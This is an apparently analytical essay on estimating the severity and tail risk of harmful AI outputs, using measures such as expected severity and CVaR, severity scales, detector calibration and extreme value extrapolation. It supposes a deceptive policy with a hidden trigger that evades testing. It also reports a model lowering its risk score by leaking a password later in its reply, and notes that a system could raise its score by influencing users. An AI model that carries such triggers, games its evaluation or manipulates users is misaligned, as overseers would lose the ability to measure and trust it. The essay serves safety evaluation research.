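*Expected severity* is the average score over all outputs, including the harmless ones. For A it is 10⁻⁶ × 10, or 10⁻⁵. For B it is 10⁻⁶ × (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000), or about 1.01 × 10⁻³, which is about 100 times A's. About 99% of B's expected severity comes from outputs that occur once in 100 million.

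Real losses may be starting to look like B's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, observes that incidents per use seem to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident seems to be growing. Someone who tracked only the incident rate would see an improvement, but the paper warns that rare, severe events could come to dominate the expected loss.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average severity of the worst share of cases. The analyst chooses a level β, such as 0.95 for the worst 5%. The *value at risk*, VaR(β), is the lowest severity that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed. CVaR averages this over all the levels from β to 1:

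CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ VaR(p) dp, from p = β to p = 1.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR to value at risk because value at risk does not reflect how bad the cases beyond it are.

| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any harm | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of harming over 1,000 people | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
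| Expected severity | 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| Average of the worst one in a million | 10 | 1,010 |
| Average of the worst one in 100 million | 10 | 100,000 |

The usual choice of 5% is little use for rare catastrophes. Nearly all of the worst 5% of B's outputs are harmless, so CVaR is just the expected severity multiplied by 20. CVaR becomes informative only when the chosen share is about as small as the probability of harm.

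The result also depends on how CVaR is defined. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies CVaR to low rewards instead of high harms, averages over every case at or beyond the value at risk. This agrees with the formula above when scores vary continuously. But B's value at risk at 95% is 0, and every output scores at least 0, so this average would include all the outputs and give 0.001 instead of 0.02.

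### One score as a family of detectors

A severity score and a yes-or-no detector are closely related. For each level t, one can define a detector that returns 1 if s(y) is above t. A score of 10 triggers exactly the detectors with t below 10, so adding up their verdicts over all levels recovers the score. Taking averages gives an identity that holds for any score that is never negative:

E[s] = ∫ Pr[s > t] dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

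For B, the flag probability is 10⁻⁶ for levels up to 10, which contributes 10⁻⁵. It is 10⁻⁸ for levels from 10 to 100,000, which contributes 99,990 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.001. These add up to the expected severity calculated earlier. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the integral becomes a sum of ten flag probabilities, one for each level from 1 to 10.

A yes-or-no detector is a severity score with only two values, 0 and 1, so its expected severity is the probability that it flags an output. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) framework can therefore include severity with little change. In the formal statement of its matching sampling principle, ARC already lets the composed function return any real number and asks for its average. Adaptive multilevel splitting would estimate the probability of exceeding each severity level as it moves to higher ones.

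But expected severity can be much harder to estimate than a flag probability. Measuring B's flag probability to within 10% takes about 100 million random runs, enough to see 100 harmful outputs. Measuring its expected severity that accurately takes about 10 billion, because the tester needs to see 100 of the very large harms. After only 100 million runs, there is a 37% chance that no very large harm has appeared, in which case B will look almost exactly like A.

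An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling has the same problem. ARC's principle allows an error proportional to the standard deviation of the output, which is about 10 for B. An estimator as accurate as a million runs could be off by 0.01, ten times the true expected severity.

False alarms also cause larger errors when they receive high severity scores. If a scoring model mistakenly gives one harmless output in 10 million a severity of 100,000, this adds 0.01 to the expected severity. The mistake raises the flag probability by only a tenth, but it makes B's expected severity look 11 times as high as it is.

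### Agreeing on a scale

To use an exceedance probability, people have to agree on which outputs are worse than the level t. To use expected severity or CVaR, they also have to agree on how many times worse one harm is than another, which most published scales don't specify.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people rate 1,250 replies from two OpenAI models as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The raters gave 141 replies a rating above safe, of which 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. The rate of harm is therefore 11.3% if low harms count, 3.7% if the line is at medium, and 0.56% if only high ones count. (Annotators wrote the prompts to cover the full range of severity, so none of these is a rate in ordinary use.)

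Averaging the ratings requires choosing a number for each level. The seven worst replies contribute 11% of the total severity if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, but 59% if they count as 1, 10 and 100. Both scales rank the replies in the same order, but a developer who wanted to lower the average would work on the mild replies under the first scale and the severe replies under the second.

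Medicine has a standard scale for the severity of harm, with five classes from the World Health Organization that run from none to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), doctors used it to rate the harm that mistaken treatment decisions could do to a patient. "Severe" covers cases such as permanent loss of function or the need for life-saving treatment. The scale works well for a decision about one patient, but it has no class for anything worse than one patient's death.

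*MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read both images and text, has a higher maximum severity. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the intent behind each test item from 0 to 10, with 4 to 6 for irreversible but non-lethal harm and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic consequences. These bands are useful for sorting test items, but adding up the scores would give absurd results. If one death scores 7 and human extinction scores 10, two separate deaths total 14 and count as worse than extinction.

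*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and a formula combined their judgments into one risk score. The paper argues that averages hide large differences in the worst 5% of cases, but its main results support this only weakly. CVaR ranked the models in the same order as the average did, except that it swapped Gemini 1.5 Pro (average 0.463, CVaR 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (average 0.449, CVaR 3.78).

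The worst 5% of 901 prompts is also only about 45 prompts, so the comparison concerns fairly common failures. Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are meaningful only for ordering replies, not as calibrated amounts of harm. A different formula that kept the same ordering could change the CVaRs, and might change which model had the higher one.

Even if people agree on a severity scale, a machine has to be able to apply it. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the same replies separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It matched the human label 93.4% of the time, mostly because nearly all the labels were "safe". It detected only 48% of the harms that people had found, and people had labeled only 23% of the harms it reported as harmful. It gave the wrong severity level to 20 of the roughly 70 harms it detected.

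### How bad an output is and how sure the detector is

A neural detector's score for an output normally expresses confidence that the output is harmful, rather than how severe the harm would be. For example, a detector might assign 0.99 to clear instructions for making a pipe bomb and 0.55 to a long, obscure plan that would contaminate a city's water, although the plan would harm far more people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 to select the most severe outputs would therefore exclude the more harmful of the two.

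If the detector's scores are well calibrated, 55% of the outputs that score 0.55 are harmful. The average score over all outputs then equals the probability that an output is harmful. This average is useful, but it would be the same for policies A and B.

Human ratings can also mix up the two quantities. The score for an online comment is often the average of several people's ratings. If each person answers only yes or no to "Is this toxic?", the average is the share who said yes. A mild insult that everyone recognises would then score higher (1) than a coded death threat that half of them missed (0.5).

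*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, which gives a harm score from 1 to 5 and a separate confidence value. The harm score doesn't quite measure severity, because the judge bases it on how far the reply advances the user's harmful goal. Complete instructions for stealing a bicycle could therefore score higher than partial instructions for making nerve gas.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces instructions that do have a judge rate the "degree of harm", from 1 to 5 with one decimal place. The instructions give no criteria for any of the numbers, so a score of 3.4 means only that this judge, given these instructions, assigned the reply 3.4.

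### Tying a machine's score to human ratings

Chen and colleagues accept that machine scores have no natural scale. They note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very offensive at work but acceptable in a historical study. Their method uses machine scores only to decide which replies to reject, and uses human ratings to measure harm.

For each of a large set of prompts, the model writes many candidate replies, and people rate how bad each one is. For a given cutoff λ on the harm detector's score, the tester keeps only the replies that score below λ and assigns each prompt the worst human rating among them. Raising λ lets in more replies, so this worst rating can't fall. The tester calculates an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of these ratings and picks the highest λ for which the limit is at most a target α at that cutoff and every lower one. In deployment, the model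 keeps generating replies until one scores below λ.

Given enough rated prompts, this controls the human-rated CVaR at the chosen confidence level, however poorly the machine's scores match people's judgments. If the match is poor, the cutoff has to be stricter, and the model has to generate more replies before one passes.

To test it, Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and generated 40 replies to each with Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. They used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, in place of human raters, and three versions of it that they had retrained on skewed data served as the machine scorers. The retrained versions' scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same order. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. With targets from 0.15 to 0.35, the CVaR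 of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases stayed within the target, and the cost fell as the correlation rose.

The method is sound for common harms, but it needs examples from the tail it controls. About 600 of the 6,000 prompts used to choose the cutoff fall in the worst 10%. To have 600 in the worst one in a million, the tester would need 600 million prompts, with human ratings for a set of replies to each. The guarantee also applies only to prompts from the same distribution. The developer must also run the scoring model on every reply in deployment, which ARC assumes will be too expensive for a careful catastrophe detector.

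### Extending the tail from milder cases

If the worst cases are too rare to sample, a tester can try to predict them from milder ones. Extreme value theory gives a standard way to do this. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u follow roughly the same formula:

Pr[s > u + z, given s > u] ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. As ξ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives severity a maximum possible value.

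Suppose one output in 1,000 harms more than 10 people, one in 10,000 harms more than 100, and one in 100,000 harms more than 1,000. These rates fit the formula with u and σ both equal to 10 and ξ equal to 1. If the pattern continues, one output in 100 million would harm more than a million people. A tester could make this prediction from a few hundred thousand runs.

The prediction is sensitive to the fit. With 100 outputs scoring above 10, chance alone leaves the exponent 1/ξ uncertain by about 10%. When the fit is extrapolated from a score of 10 to a million, that uncertainty changes the predicted probability by a factor of about three in either direction.

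Expected severity is even less certain in this example. By the integral identity, every tenfold range of harm contributes about 0.023 to it, whether the range is 10 to 100 people or 1 million to 10 million. The total keeps growing up to the largest possible harm, so it depends mostly on harms that the tester has never observed.

The choice of quantity to extrapolate also matters. Jones and colleagues predicted how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a given threshold. This is an exceedance probability, but their score measures how likely a query is to produce the behaviour, not how much harm would follow. Similarly, extrapolating the tail of a detector's confidence predicts how often the policy will produce outputs that are more obviously harmful than any seen so far, but those outputs may not cause more harm.

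Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two conditions that Jones and colleagues' straight-line forecasts depend on. The tail has to stay close to exponential on the chosen scale out to the size of the deployment, and the test set has to include the kinds of input that produce the highest scores. They tested the forecast on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

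They also built a test in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately hard attacks, but 0.32% contained strings that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these. In that case, its ten highest scores come only from the ordinary attacks.

They address this by training the model until the forecast is accurate. This training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training set has to include the rare attacks, so the method would not help with a trigger that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked over 8,000 longer replies from each version of one model and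 found 388 leaks before training and none after.

Fitting a tail to mild cases is reasonable when the worst cases are larger versions of the same thing. For instance, an engineering assistant that misplaces decimal points will usually cause small errors and occasionally a large one, and the small errors give some evidence of how common the large ones are. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that in many systems some extreme events, called "dragon-kings", lie beyond the tail extrapolated from the other events. *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines them as events from a different population, with a different mechanism, and gives the example of large falls in financial markets. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a dragon-king needs some extra amplifying mechanism that may not always be present, and such events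 are hard to tell apart from ordinary large ones.

A deceptive policy could easily behave this way. Suppose its accidents harm more than 10 people once in 1,000 outputs, and become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in severity. A curve fitted to these accidents would forecast harm to more than a million people once in 10 trillion outputs. But suppose the policy also tries to harm millions when it sees a hidden trigger, which appears in one input in a billion. The true probability is then 10,000 times the forecast. A million test runs would have a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, and the accidents would fit the curve perfectly.

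### From severity to goodness

An estimator that reads the network's internals might find the mechanism behind the trigger, but it would still need a function to score how bad the result is. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the scoring function ARC needs as one that gives "goodness scores". Unlike a severity score, this function has to rank good outcomes as well as bad ones.

Averaging goodness would also let benefits offset catastrophes. B harms 100,000 people at once about every 100 million uses, which averages to about 0.001 people per output. If each ordinary answer did as much good as sparing 0.002 people from serious harm, B's average score would be positive. ARC's definition of catastrophe as something that "must never occur" rules out this offsetting. A developer who wants to keep that rule can limit the probability of exceeding a severity level and leave benefits out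 of the calculation.

The author grants that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well. He would rather have an AI system help users stay safe and learn about the world, and leave the hard questions for them to decide later. But if a score depends on a user's later judgment, a system could raise it by influencing the user instead of improving anything. He regards distinguishing influence from improvement as a technical problem.
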